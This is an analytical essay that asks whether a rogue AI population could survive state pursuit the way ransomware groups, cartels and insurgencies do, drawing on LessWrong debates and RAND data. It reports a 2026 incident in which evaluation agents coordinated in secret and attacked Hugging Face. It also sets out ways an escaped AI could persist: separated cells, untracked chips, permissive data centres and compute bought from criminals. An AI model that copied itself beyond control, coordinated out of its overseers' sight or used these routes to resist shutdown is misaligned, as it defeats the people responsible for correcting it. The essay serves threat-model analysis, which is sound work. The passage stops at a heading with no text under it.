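# How criminal networks and insurgencies survive state pursuit, and whether a rogue AI population could do the same

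## The organizations compared, and the argument from them to rogue AI

Ransomware groups, drug cartels and guerrilla movements often keep operating for years while capable authorities try to stop them. This persistence needs explaining, because the state usually has more money, more people and the law on its side. Accounts of how these groups survive repeatedly describe four methods. Outlawed groups find safe havens, which are physical or digital places where pursuers cannot or will not act against them. They launder money, hiding where criminal income came from so that they can use it. They corrupt officials and employees, using payments, favours or threats to get protection, information or inaction. And they build in redundancy by keeping spare people, units or copies, so that no single loss ends the organization.

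AI safety researchers have drawn on the same record in debating whether a rogue AI population could survive state pursuit. A rogue AI population is a group of running AI agents, often copies of one model, that no person or organization controls. An agent is an AI model set up to work through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some argue that if a few thousand people in the hills can outlast an army, a few thousand programs scattered across the world's computers might outlast the police. The strength of that argument depends on how the human organizations work.

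### Ransomware groups, cartels and guerrillas

A ransomware group breaks into the computers of a company, hospital or town council, encrypts the files and demands payment for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. In the usual business model, called ransomware-as-a-service, a core group maintains the extortion software, the payment site and the site for publishing stolen files, while affiliates choose the victims and carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Affiliates may never learn a core member's real name. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that the administrator of LockBit, one of the most active of these services, typically kept 20 percent of each ransom. The division of labour helps both the core group and its affiliates survive, because affiliates can switch to another service if theirs disappears, and the core group can recruit replacements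 for any affiliates it loses. The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol lead much of the pursuit, with technical help from private security firms. They can seize servers more easily than they can arrest people, because many core operators live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

Drug cartels make or buy illegal drugs, smuggle them across borders and sell them wholesale. The name is misleading, because economists use "cartel" for a set of firms that agree on prices, while the Medellín and Cali organizations in Colombia, and later the Sinaloa and Jalisco organizations in Mexico, have fought their competitors with guns. Families or factions at the centre hold the contacts with suppliers and buyers, regional bosses hold the smuggling corridors, and growers, chemists, drivers, gunmen and money launderers work for them more like contractors than employees, so a cartel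 is usually not a single hierarchy. Because its product is physical, a cartel needs roads, ports and border crossings, and therefore the cooperation of the officials who watch them. The police, soldiers and prosecutors of the countries where it works pursue it, often alongside the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

An insurgency is an organized armed campaign by a non-state group against a government. Guerrilla movements fight insurgencies with small units that avoid open battle against a stronger army. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), which took up arms in 1964 and signed a peace agreement in 2016, grouped its fighters into local fronts and the fronts into regional blocs, under a small secretariat of commanders. Fronts recruited, fought and raised money in their own districts, much of it from taxes on coca and from kidnapping, so a front could carry on for some time without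 orders. Armies hunt guerrillas with aircraft, artillery and informers, often with a foreign ally's help. Governments also negotiate political settlements with guerrillas, though not with ransomware gangs, because guerrillas want things a government can grant, such as land, amnesty or seats in parliament.

State pursuit is the sustained effort of police, intelligence services or armed forces to end an organization. It can involve anything from a server seizure to an air campaign, and a group that has survived one kind has not shown that it could survive the other.

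### Three forms of rogue AI

An AI population is rogue when nobody controls it, whether or not it copies itself. If a company's software rents servers and starts more copies of itself, it is not rogue as long as the company's staff can switch the copies off, and the company's legal position is ordinary. A swarm of agents directed by a criminal is not rogue either, because the criminal is using it as a tool. The most important difference among rogue populations is what they run on.

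Some rogue AI populations would run on copied weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file can run the model if they have the compute, meaning the specialized chips and the power to run them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. If a thief, or an agent working inside the company, copied the file to outside machines, the company could no longer stop the model by closing an account. The population would then have a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, but would need data-centre hardware to run it. *Why autonomous replicating agents are probably not an ...*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats that need as a serious weakness. Its author argues that chips that can run frontier models are so valuable that their owners do not neglect them the way people neglect other computers, and would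 probably wipe and restart a data centre that intruders had openly taken over.

Other populations would run on openly released weights, which anyone can download. Their agents would not need to steal the weights, and developers cannot recall copies already in circulation. Small open models are much less capable than frontier ones, but they run on far less powerful machines. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that a decent graphics card or a recent Apple computer is enough. Another commenter described a paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in which agents built on small open models broke into other machines and installed a copy of the model wherever the hardware allowed. Where it did not, the new agent used the model running on its parent's machine. The post's author expects such agents to achieve little once defenders use frontier models to find and repair weaknesses first.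 A reply reasonably asked how much of that repair work was actually going on.

A hosted agent runs on a model served by a company and stops if the company cuts access. This makes it the easiest kind of agent to stop, provided the company knows which agents to cut off. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could presumably have cut off the agents at any time, but according to its own technical report, it did not find out that they had probably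 carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

The forms can mix. A commenter on the 2026 post imagined agents that run on a small local model by default and switch to a stronger one, local or hosted, whenever they can get access to one. A provider that cut off such an agent would make it less capable but would not shut it down.

### The exchange on LessWrong

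On 31 May 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, published *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Autonomous replication and adaptation, which forum writers shorten to ARA, is the ability of an AI system to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and adjust to the obstacles it meets there. Segerie argued that if a suitable chip rents for a dollar an hour, an agent that can earn that much continuously and without help can pay for itself. One that earns more can pay for copies, whose number grows until something limits it. He thought that early versions might be "very dumb" and that society might stop them. But he thought a version that could also adapt to evade detection and shutdown would, like an endemic virus, be practically impossible to eradicate, because it could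 lie dormant on private computers, people could relaunch it, and it would need to persist in only one place to spread again. He put the probability that this would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of human control at 60 percent.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, took the opposite view in the comments. He wrote that rogue agents would have to live "at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting off attempts to find them, while trying to keep pace with AI companies on far less compute. Once they spent a lot of money, they would also have to fool ordinary law enforcement. He accepted that a superintelligence could do all this. For models at or slightly above human level, he worried more about the millions of copies that people would deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered that rogue agents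 would have more skilled labour than any human organization has ever had. Ngo replied that more labour makes agents easier to detect, and that paying for compute is relatively easy to stop, even though crime is hard to stop (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*).

Hjalmar Wijk, who describes his work at METR as threat modelling and risk assessment, disagreed about the compute. In a forum reply (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*), he assumed that the agents already had money. He thought that no state could deny them all chips in a world like that of 2024, because great numbers of gaming and data-centre chips sat untracked around the world, sellers and landlords checked identities lightly, and people could buy on the agents' behalf. If the United States and its allies began confiscating chips, he thought some other country would have laxer rules. The agents would also need somewhere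 to put the machines, and he expected some data-centre operators to ask few questions.

Last, the rogue AIs would need to avoid being shut down. Wijk imagined them split into "dozens or hundreds of separate 'cells'", each with enough labour to develop its own approach to security, so that a mistake in one would not expose the rest. He thought such a population might well escape complete shutdown, since insurgent groups and hacker networks had proved very hard to eliminate fully even when their pursuers spent heavily.

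The comment makes this comparison in one sentence, without naming an insurgency or hacker network or giving a figure for how often such groups survive. It is still a better comparison for this question than the virus, which persists without a budget or a plan. Guerrillas and ransomware crews have to earn money, recruit, hide and respond to people who are studying them, and a rogue AI population that pays for its own chips would have to do much the same.

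Dividing into cells takes hardware, and estimates elsewhere in the thread give a rough idea of how much. Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a frontier model might fill 5 terabytes even when compressed, and that eight to twelve servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, might hold them. Wijk assumed a model of 10 terabytes on twenty such servers. He judged ordinary data-centre connections between them "borderline" but probably sufficient, and estimated an output of perhaps 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for many agents at once. Twenty servers hold 160 chips, so a hundred cells, each with its own copy of a model that size, would need 16,000. Cells that ran small open models would need far fewer chips. Cells that shared a machine would also need fewer, but they would lose the separation that was supposed to protect them.

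Wijk claimed only that roughly human-level rogue AIs, in a world much like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down fully even if the world made a concerted effort. He did not think they could acquire 5 percent of the world's AI chips or compete with a well-resourced legitimate organization. He expected the world to shut them out of most of the chip supply, and their position to worsen as producers handled newer chips with more care. He did not think that the skills needed to survive would by themselves let an AI take over or do significant damage. He also did not think the field should give much attention to the threat of fairly unintelligent agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves. When Greenblatt objected that an AI could also do serious harm from inside the company that built it, Wijk agreed that he had been speaking only of rogue agents acting on their own.

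Wijk's claim depends heavily on the word "fully". A movement reduced to thirty fugitives has not been fully eliminated, but few governments would worry much about it. The 2026 LessWrong post was written after the attack on Hugging Face to rebut renewed worry about self-copying agents. It forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1 percent of the compute used to run AI models, and argues that defenders could probably stop "the vast majority" of them. Both statements are compatible with Wijk's claim.

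### The argument in four premises

Wijk did not set the argument out in steps. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Some outlawed organizations survive determined state pursuit.
2. They survive by identifiable means.
3. A rogue AI population could reproduce enough of those means.
4. It would face pursuit no more effective than the pursuit those organizations faced.

If all four are true, a rogue AI population could persist as well, but the premises don't establish how likely that is or how large a surviving population would be.

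Premise 1 would be false if the long-lived groups survived only because states had other priorities and pursued them half-heartedly. It would also be false if only a group's name survived, used by new people who commit similar crimes after the police have broken up the original group. Even if the premise is true, it covers only "some" organizations, and a pursued group's chances of survival could still be low. Well-known cases can hide this, because the FARC is famous partly for having lasted and hardly anyone remembers the groups that an army destroyed in their first year.

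The candidates for the "identifiable means" in premise 2 are safe havens, laundering, corruption and redundancy. The premise fails if the surviving groups lasted for other reasons, such as a population that shares their grievance, a foreign government that arms them, a steady demand for cocaine, or luck. Groups that collapsed early may also have had havens and spare commanders. If so, the four means are common among outlawed organizations but do not explain why a few of them last, and an AI population that copied them would not have copied what made the survivors last.

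Whether an AI population could reproduce these arrangements depends partly on how much each relies on its users being human. A bribe works because the official believes that the briber will pay again, or will have him hurt if he talks. A haven in the mountains works because villagers bring food. If such arrangements need bodies, kinship or a reputation for violence, premise 3 is doubtful. It is also doubtful if copies of one model are so alike that a single flaw exposes every cell, or if the need for chips gives pursuers leverage they never had over people. The answer may differ for copied weights, open weights and hosted agents. A commenter on the 2026 post described a possible shortcut, in which criminals with hidden chips, electricity and a slow internet connection could sell computing to rogue agents for cryptocurrency. The agents would then be customers of an existing underworld and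 would not need to build their own.

Premise 4 could be false for any of several reasons. States might pursue rogue AI harder than they have pursued any cartel, using their own AI systems for much of the search and getting help from the few companies that control most frontier hardware. They might also feel less restraint, because soldiers who hunt guerrillas have to consider civilians, courts and public opinion, while wiping a server kills nobody, even if it costs the owner a good deal. Ngo took constant pursuit for granted, but not everyone in the 2024 thread did. One commenter beneath Segerie's post gave a roughly 60 percent chance that humanity would respond to AI autonomy with great caution, including hunting down all autonomous AIs, and thought the arguments could not justify more than about 70 percent.

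## What survival means and how often outlawed groups achieve it

Premise 1 is that some outlawed organizations survive determined state pursuit. Counting the survivors depends on whether survival refers to the members, the organization, its name, or the trade or cause it served. Members survive if they are alive, free and still active. The organization is how they work together, meaning who gives the orders, who holds the money, and which tools and contacts they share. The name is what recruits, victims and the police know the group by. The trade or cause might be extortion, cocaine sales or a revolution in Peru. Any of these can end while the others continue, and news that a gang has "collapsed" or "returned" is often only about its name.

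### Groups that partly survived

DarkSide, the ransomware service behind the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, closed about a week after the attack. Another service, BlackMatter, appeared that summer and closed in the autumn, and a third, AlphV (also called BlackCat), appeared soon after. The FBI said in 2022 that many of AlphV's developers and money launderers had links to the two earlier groups. Many of the members, and probably much of the organization, carried on through both changes of name.

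AlphV collapsed in 2024 after police action, and its affiliates scattered. One of them, who had attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, continued the same crime without the group. According to The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups*, this hacker then offered the stolen data through a different service, RansomHub, which expelled the hacker almost a year later.

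LockBit's name survived an international police operation that disrupted the service in February 2024, and the service relaunched in September 2025 as LockBit 5.0. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 79 claimed victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 163 in the next. The number then fell, and by the third quarter of 2026 LockBit was no longer among the ten most active groups. Researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) suggest that affiliates who had moved to rival services found new partners there and chose not to return.

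It is harder to judge whether a cartel has survived when it splits. The Zetas began in the late 1990s as enforcers for Mexico's Gulf cartel, which recruited the first of them from the army's special forces. In 2010 they broke away and fought the cartel for smuggling routes in north-eastern Mexico. The Gulf cartel kept its name but lost much of its armed strength. Both groups later broke into smaller factions, but drugs kept crossing the US border throughout.

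Shining Path, a Maoist movement, began its war against the Peruvian state in 1980. Police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in Lima in 1992, and attacks fell steeply. He called from prison for a peace agreement, and many of his followers stopped fighting. A remnant stayed in the coca-growing valleys, lived largely off the cocaine trade and stepped up its attacks again in the 2000s. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, in a 2010 study for RAND, an American research organization, cite its re-emergence as an example of how a "defeated" insurgency can hibernate and come back. But the movement that came back was a few hundred people in remote valleys, whereas Guzmán's organization had threatened the capital. The name and some members had survived, but the organization was mostly gone, and it is debatable how much of the cause was left.

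The members of a rogue AI population are its running agents. A guerrilla who is killed cannot be brought back, but anyone with the weights and enough compute can restart the model behind a wiped agent. Without the agent's records, though, the new one would know nothing of what the old one had been doing. A file of unused weights does not count as persistence because it is not operating, but it could make a return possible years later. If the authorities shut down one population and somebody launches another from the same open weights, the practice of launching rogue agents has survived, much as the ransomware trade survived AlphV. Segerie's claim that such agents would be practically impossible to eradicate is most plausible for this kind of survival. Ngo and Wijk were arguing mainly about the organization, which has to keep paying for chips and coordinating its agents while people hunt for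 it.

### How long insurgencies last

Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* covers 89 insurgencies, which RAND analysts classified by their outcomes as of 2006. Governments had won 28 and lost 26. Another 19 had ended with neither side getting everything it wanted, and 16 were ongoing. The median length was ten years, and insurgencies that reached a decisive turning point around then typically took another six years to trail off.

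Connable and Libicki found that the longer an insurgency lasted, the more likely the government was to win. Mao Zedong had taught that a guerrilla movement with enough popular support was almost impossible to destroy, and many later writers have assumed instead that time favours the guerrillas. Connable and Libicki call the relationship they found weak, and it rests on few cases. Only twelve of the insurgencies that had ended by 2006 had lasted twenty years or more, and governments won seven of those and lost three. In *How Insurgencies End; Key Indicators, Tipping Points, and Strategy* (2010), its press release for the study, RAND explains that governments are usually stronger, better organized and more professional. RAND also reports there that weak insurgencies still won half of their decided cases.

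The authors warn that their findings are "correlative and not necessarily causative". Insurgents with a foreign sponsor won more often, for example, but sponsors may prefer to back movements that are already doing well. The authors also warn that an average cannot predict how long any particular insurgency will last, and they advise readers not to trust a difference in outcomes of less than about 20 percent with samples of this size.

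The ten-year median has two drawbacks as evidence about persistence. First, it measures how long wars last, and a war can end in victory for the insurgents as well as defeat. The 26 movements that won had survived, although they were no longer outlaws. Second, the median covers only insurgencies that got past the "proto" stage, so it leaves out movements that the police broke up while they were still small.

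### How terrorist groups ended

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), another RAND study, examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members, which makes them closer in size to a ransomware crew than to the FARC. The study counted a group as ended when it committed no more attacks under its name, and assigned each ending to its main cause. The percentages that Jones, Libicki and others usually quote cover 268 of the groups. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's counts, add the rest.

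| What became of the group | Groups | Share of the 268 | Share of the 404 whose names ended | Share of all 648 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to politics | 114 | 43% | 28% | 18% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% | 17% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Splintered | 136 | left out | 34% | 21% |
| Still active in 2006 | 244 | left out | left out | 38% |

A group splintered if its members left to join another terrorist group or to start a new one. Jones and Libicki left out these 136 groups because the members had not given up terrorism, which makes sense if the question is how terrorism stops. (A footnote in the book gives splintering as 28 percent of the 404 endings, but 136 out of 404 is 34 percent.) Elsewhere they write that 62 percent of all terrorist groups have ended, which includes the splintered ones. Only 41 percent of all groups ended in a way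 that took most of their members out of terrorism. Splintering accounted for a larger share of endings among religious groups, 26 out of 45.

Policing or military force ended 127 of the 648 groups, about a fifth. The other four-fifths did not necessarily withstand pursuit. Some turned to politics because the police had made violence too risky, others probably splintered under pressure, and some of the 244 still active had only recently formed.

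A group's peak size was the best single predictor of its fate. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Larger groups also tended to last longer. But the study notes that groups that last longer have more time to recruit, so the correlation does not show that a group would last long if it started with thousands of members, as a rogue AI population might.

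### The yearly chance of ending

Suppose an insurgency has the same chance, *h*, of ending each year. If the median insurgency lasts ten years, then (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.5. The tenth root of 0.5 is about 0.933, so *h* is about 0.067, or 6.7 percent a year. At that rate, a quarter of insurgencies would last twenty years and an eighth would last thirty.

The 89 insurgencies in the RAND study ended at a rate that varied with their age. Forty-six lasted at least ten years, and 23 of those ended within the next six. At a constant rate of 6.7 percent a year, about 16 would have. Of the 21 known to have lasted more than sixteen years (two more had not reached that age by 2006), only three ended in the following eight years, compared with about nine at the constant rate. Some of this variation may be luck, since the numbers are small, but there are good reasons to expect the risk of ending to change with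 age.

A new group has little money, few recruits and no tested way of spotting an informer, so a couple of arrests can finish it. An older group has solved some of those problems, but its pursuers have had time to study it, its sponsors may have lost interest and its commanders are getting old. The rate at which groups end can also fall with age because the fragile ones end first. If half of 100 groups are fragile, with a 50 percent chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 3 percent chance, about 27 will end in the first year. After five years nearly all the fragile groups will have ended, and the yearly rate among the survivors will be about 5 percent, even though no group has become better at surviving. A group's age alone therefore doesn't show whether it learned how to survive or was sturdy from the start.

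Sorting also affects the datasets. A group that plants one bomb and gives up may never appear in the press reports that researchers use to build their lists. The database behind Jones and Libicki's study recorded only international attacks until 1998, so a group that attacked only at home before then could easily have been missed. If the missing groups are mostly short-lived ones, the data overstate how long the average group survives.

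The political scientist David Rapoport estimated in 1992 that perhaps 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year, and dozens of later works repeated the figure. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked it against eight global datasets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less averaged 52 percent, but ranged from 25 percent in Jones and Libicki's data to 74 percent in a much larger set that Laura Dugan built from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks. Phillips thinks the smaller datasets probably miss small, short-lived groups, while the larger ones may overcount them by listing aliases and cells as separate groups. Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, who worked partly from RAND's data, found the same group listed under different versions of its name and removed the repeats.

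Phillips also reports how many of the groups that survived their first year ended before their tenth: 62 percent in Jones and Libicki's data, 78 percent in Dugan's and 35 percent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's. Combined with the first-year figures, these imply that roughly 29 percent of groups reached ten years in the first dataset, 6 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. Much of this variation seems to come from disagreement about what counts as a group. The finding that groups are less likely to end in a given year after their first is more robust. In Jones and Libicki's data, the rate fell from 25 percent in the first year to an average of about 10 percent a year over the next nine, and in Dugan's it fell from 74 percent to about 15.

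A rogue AI population that had just escaped would also be a new group, so the first-year figures are a better starting point for judging its chances than the ten-year median for insurgencies. The insurgencies behind that median had already survived the stage at which many movements fail.

### Ransomware names that open and close

Ransomware groups come and go much faster. Security firms track them by the names on leak sites, where gangs list their victims and publish stolen files. One firm, Malwarebytes, estimated in 2025 that about 50 new groups had appeared and about 30 had exited in each of the previous three years, The Record reported. In *Threat Actors Surge*, the security firm Black Kite found 127 groups that had named a victim in the twelve months to March 2026, up from 96 a year earlier. Since 61 of the 127 were new, about 30 of the earlier 96 must have dropped out. The median lifespan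 fell from 12.8 months for groups that emerged in the spring and summer of 2024 to 4.9 months for those that emerged a year later.

Check Point's latest quarterly figures, reported by Help Net Security, cover July to September 2026. In those months 117 names claimed at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter. Fifty-one of the 117 had posted nothing in the previous quarter. Forty-two of those were new, so the other nine had returned after a silence. Only 66 names were therefore active in both quarters, which means that 25 of the earlier 91, or 27%, had stopped posting. Some of those 25 will presumably return too.

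Other firms get different totals. Cohesity counted 109 active groups and 35 new ones for the same quarter, according to ITPro's *The biggest change in ransomware is not simply that attacks are becoming* (2026). For all of 2025, Digitalisation World's *Ransomware surge* gives 124 active groups, 73 of them new.

Experienced affiliates and developers may be behind the latest ransomware groups, so NCC Group, another security firm, recommends calling them "newly observed brands rather than entirely new threat actors", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). The Gentlemen, one of the two most active groups of 2026, is a likely example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that researchers at Nord Security think its founder used to run one of the top affiliate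 crews at Qilin, the other most active group, and left after a dispute over an unpaid share. He then offered his former colleagues 90 percent of each ransom, rather than the usual 70 to 80 percent. A tracker would count The Gentlemen as a new group, though its people had been in the business for some time.

The number of named groups is also a poor guide to the size of the ransomware trade. The security firm ReliaQuest found that the number of victims on leak sites rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, even though the number of active groups fell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*. Over a longer period both have grown. Check Point counted 85 groups and about 1,590 victims in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware's Fragmentation Reaches a Breaking Point While LockBit Returns*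 (2025), and 2,830 victims a year later. The victim counts rely on the gangs' own claims, and at least one gang seems to have added old cases to its list, but such additions probably don't explain the whole rise.

When a group stops operating under its name, its members are often still free, because the agencies that took down its servers have struggled to make arrests, as The Record reported. Police do sometimes succeed, as in 2026, when Spanish and German forces working with Europol broke up a group called KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16 in Alicante.

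## Safe havens

Police could arrest the suspected KillSec operator, a teenager, because the suspect lived in Alicante, Spain. If the teenager had lived in Russia and attacked only foreigners, Russia would have been a safe haven, because the police there would probably have done nothing.

In a voluntary haven, a foreign state shelters the group or tolerates its presence. In an involuntary haven, the state wants the group gone but cannot expel it. An internal haven is territory the group holds in the country where it operates, such as a mountain range or part of a city. In all three, a group can rest, train, store supplies and plan without moving every night.

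RAND's *How Insurgencies End* notes that the lack of a safe haven crippled nearly every urban insurgency. The Brazilian guerrilla leader Carlos Marighella had told urban guerrillas to manage without a rear area. Che Guevara also distrusted fixed bases and wanted his fighters always on the march, but RAND notes that his theory worked only in the mountains of Cuba.

### Insurgencies with and without havens

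RAND sorted the 89 insurgencies it studied by whether they had a haven and whether the host gave it willingly. It counted a state that merely tolerated the insurgents as a willing host. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from RAND's counts.

| Haven | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Ongoing in 2006 | Insurgents' share of decided wars | Governments' wins as a share of all |
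|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 12 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 63% | 26% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 21% |
| None | 13 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 19% | 45% |

RAND concludes that a haven makes an insurgent victory more likely only if the host provides it voluntarily. Insurgents with an involuntary haven won three of their six decided wars. That is about the average rate for all insurgents, but much better than the 19 percent for insurgents with no haven. With so few cases, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if involuntary havens did not help insurgents win.

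A cartel or a rogue AI population only has to avoid defeat, not win, so the last column matters more here. Governments had defeated a quarter of the insurgencies that had a foreign haven, whether voluntary or involuntary, and 45 percent of those that had none. That gap of 20 percentage points is about the smallest that RAND thinks samples of this size can support. Insurgencies can also survive without a foreign haven, since eight of the sixteen still going in 2006 had none. Some of those eight may have held territory at home, which the table does not record. RAND thinks such internal havens are perhaps as valuable as voluntary ones abroad.

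State sponsorship, meaning money, arms, training or troops from a government, had a clearer effect. RAND found that sponsored insurgents won about two decided wars for each one they lost. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they won one for every four they lost. That is not much better than the record of insurgents without a sponsor, who won one for every six they lost (3 wins and 18 losses). RAND calls the effect of withdrawal one of its most robust findings.

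The effects of sponsorship and havens are hard to separate because a state that arms a movement usually also lets it cross the border. Of the 14 insurgencies with an involuntary haven, one the host did not choose to provide, five had no outside support and three had very little. RAND therefore suspects that a voluntary haven is mainly a sign of wider help from the host, and that the safe place matters less.

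A host can end a safe haven quickly, as Yugoslavia did during the Greek civil war. Communist insurgents trained and resupplied there, and whenever the Greek army drove them out of their mountain bases, they withdrew across the border and later returned. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border in July 1949 because he had broken with the Soviet Union and the Greek party had sided with Moscow. The fighters in the mountains had no influence over this dispute between communist governments. The war ended later that year. The Greek army had also improved by then, and the insurgents had weakened themselves by fighting conventional battles against a force about ten times their size.

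A haven also loses its value if the group cannot get in and out. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014) describes how France sealed Algeria's borders with Tunisia and Morocco in 1958, using electrified fences, mines, sensors and patrols. The Algerian insurgents kept their camps on the far side, but Reider cites estimates that infiltration fell by as much as 90 percent. France won the military campaign but still gave up Algeria in 1962. Rhodesia laid a minefield along its border in the 1970s, but the minefield failed to stop insurgents because nobody watched or patrolled it.

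Reider argues that outside support is usually decisive, but not all the scholars he reviews agree. Chalmers Johnson pointed out in 1962 that the guerrillas who won in China and Cuba had no secure refuge abroad, and he thought the loyalty of local civilians determined how useful a foreign haven was. Cuba's government was corrupt and its army demoralized, so Castro's success may be weak evidence of how a group without a haven would do against a capable state.

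### The Taliban in Pakistan

In late 2001 American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power. The survivors crossed into Pakistan and settled around the city of Quetta and in the tribal areas along the border, much of which was closed to government forces. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize districts in southern Afghanistan. The leadership ran the war from Quetta and quickly replaced the commanders it lost. RAND classed the haven as voluntary, though it had only local support. Media reports in 2009 said parts of the Pakistani government were still supplying the Taliban with money and equipment while Pakistani army units were fighting them.

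Pakistan's generals feared an Afghan government friendly to India, and they saw the Taliban as a way to have influence in Kabul once the Americans left. Pakistan denied sheltering the group while accepting billions of dollars in American aid. The United States moved many of its supplies through Pakistan, so it had reason not to make Pakistan choose between the Taliban and the United States.

Pakistan might have ended the arrangement if it had decided that sheltering the Taliban did it more harm than good. RAND expected that the Taliban would then lose their winter refuge, one of their main supply hubs and their best recruiting grounds. Twenty years of American pressure did not persuade Pakistan to end it, and the Taliban stopped needing the haven when they took Kabul in August 2021. How much the haven helped them is uncertain, because they also had wide support among Pashtuns, who live on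 both sides of the border, and an income from drugs.

Pakistan's gains did not last. The Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that fights Pakistan's government, found shelter in Afghanistan, and in October 2025 Pakistani and Afghan forces fought along the border.

### Ransomware groups in Russia

Russia's government tolerates ransomware groups that extort foreigners. These groups have long forbidden their affiliates to attack targets in Russia and other former Soviet states. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) reports that since May 2024 operators have also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Brazil. The operators probably fear losing their protection if they attack a state friendly to Russia.

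The state seems to get several things in return. Recorded Future, a security company that collects messages from criminal forums, thinks that, most likely, the groups pay security officials for protection and the services ask them for data or attacks. Its best evidence comes from the leaked chats of Conti, a large ransomware group, and its sister group Trickbot. One member gave Russian military intelligence a list, possibly of targets, and knew that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. In 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files, although it is unclear whether anyone had ordered the attack. Recorded Future calls some of this evidence anecdotal.

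A haven can also harm the group it shelters. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Conti published a statement, reproduced by Recorded Future, siding with the Russian government. Within days, someone who supported Ukraine leaked the group's internal messages, and Conti shut down that spring.

Russian authorities do arrest cybercriminals, mostly when foreign pressure is high and the suspects are of little use to them. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized infrastructure belonging to Cryptex, UAPS and PM2BTC, three services that laundered criminal money. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced an investigation into Cryptex and UAPS, nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could have prepared such a large case in a week, and infers that Russian authorities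 had been watching the services for some time. It had seen no Russian action against four Trickbot members whom German police had added to the EU's most-wanted list. It attributes the difference to Conti and Trickbot having supplied intelligence, while the laundering services supplied only money, but allows that it may also depend on which agency handled each case. Even groups that face trial can expect leniency. Members of REvil, another ransomware group, got lighter sentences than an American court could have given them.

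This haven will probably last as long as the groups avoid Russian victims, stay useful and do not embarrass the government too badly. It could end if Russia reached a diplomatic settlement with the West, or if a group's attack hurt Russia or one of its partners. The groups would have little warning, because the services that protect them know who many of their members are and where they live.

### Cartel territory in Mexico

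Mexico's cartels have havens inside the country. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of the US military's Northern Command, said that criminal organizations operated in ungoverned areas covering 30 to 35 percent of Mexico. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador rejected the claim. Any single percentage is misleading, because the Mexican army can enter almost any town if it sends enough soldiers. Whether a town is a haven depends on what happens while the soldiers are there and after they leave.

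In October 2019 soldiers in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Gunmen blocked roads across the city and attacked the security forces, and the government let him go within hours. In January 2023 it sent a much larger force and captured him near the city. Ten soldiers and 19 suspected gunmen died. Mexico extradited him to the United States that September, but the Sinaloa cartel continued to operate in the state.

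The hosts here are the residents and the local authorities. The cartel gives some residents wages, loans or protection from rival gangs, but many get only threats. Officials may take bribes or fear for their families. None of them could easily ask the cartel to leave. In 2013, farmers in Michoacán formed armed self-defence groups against the Knights Templar cartel, which had been extorting them, and federal forces intervened the next year. By early 2015 the cartel's main leaders were dead or in prison. Other armed groups then took over much of its territory and trade.

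According to RAND, al-Qaeda in Iraq lost its havens in the western province of Anbar within about a year in 2007, after local tribes turned against it and troops moved into small outposts and stayed. Many of its fighters moved north to Mosul. Internal havens, then, usually end when a rival authority, sometimes another cartel, takes lasting control with the residents' help.

### Possible havens for a rogue AI population

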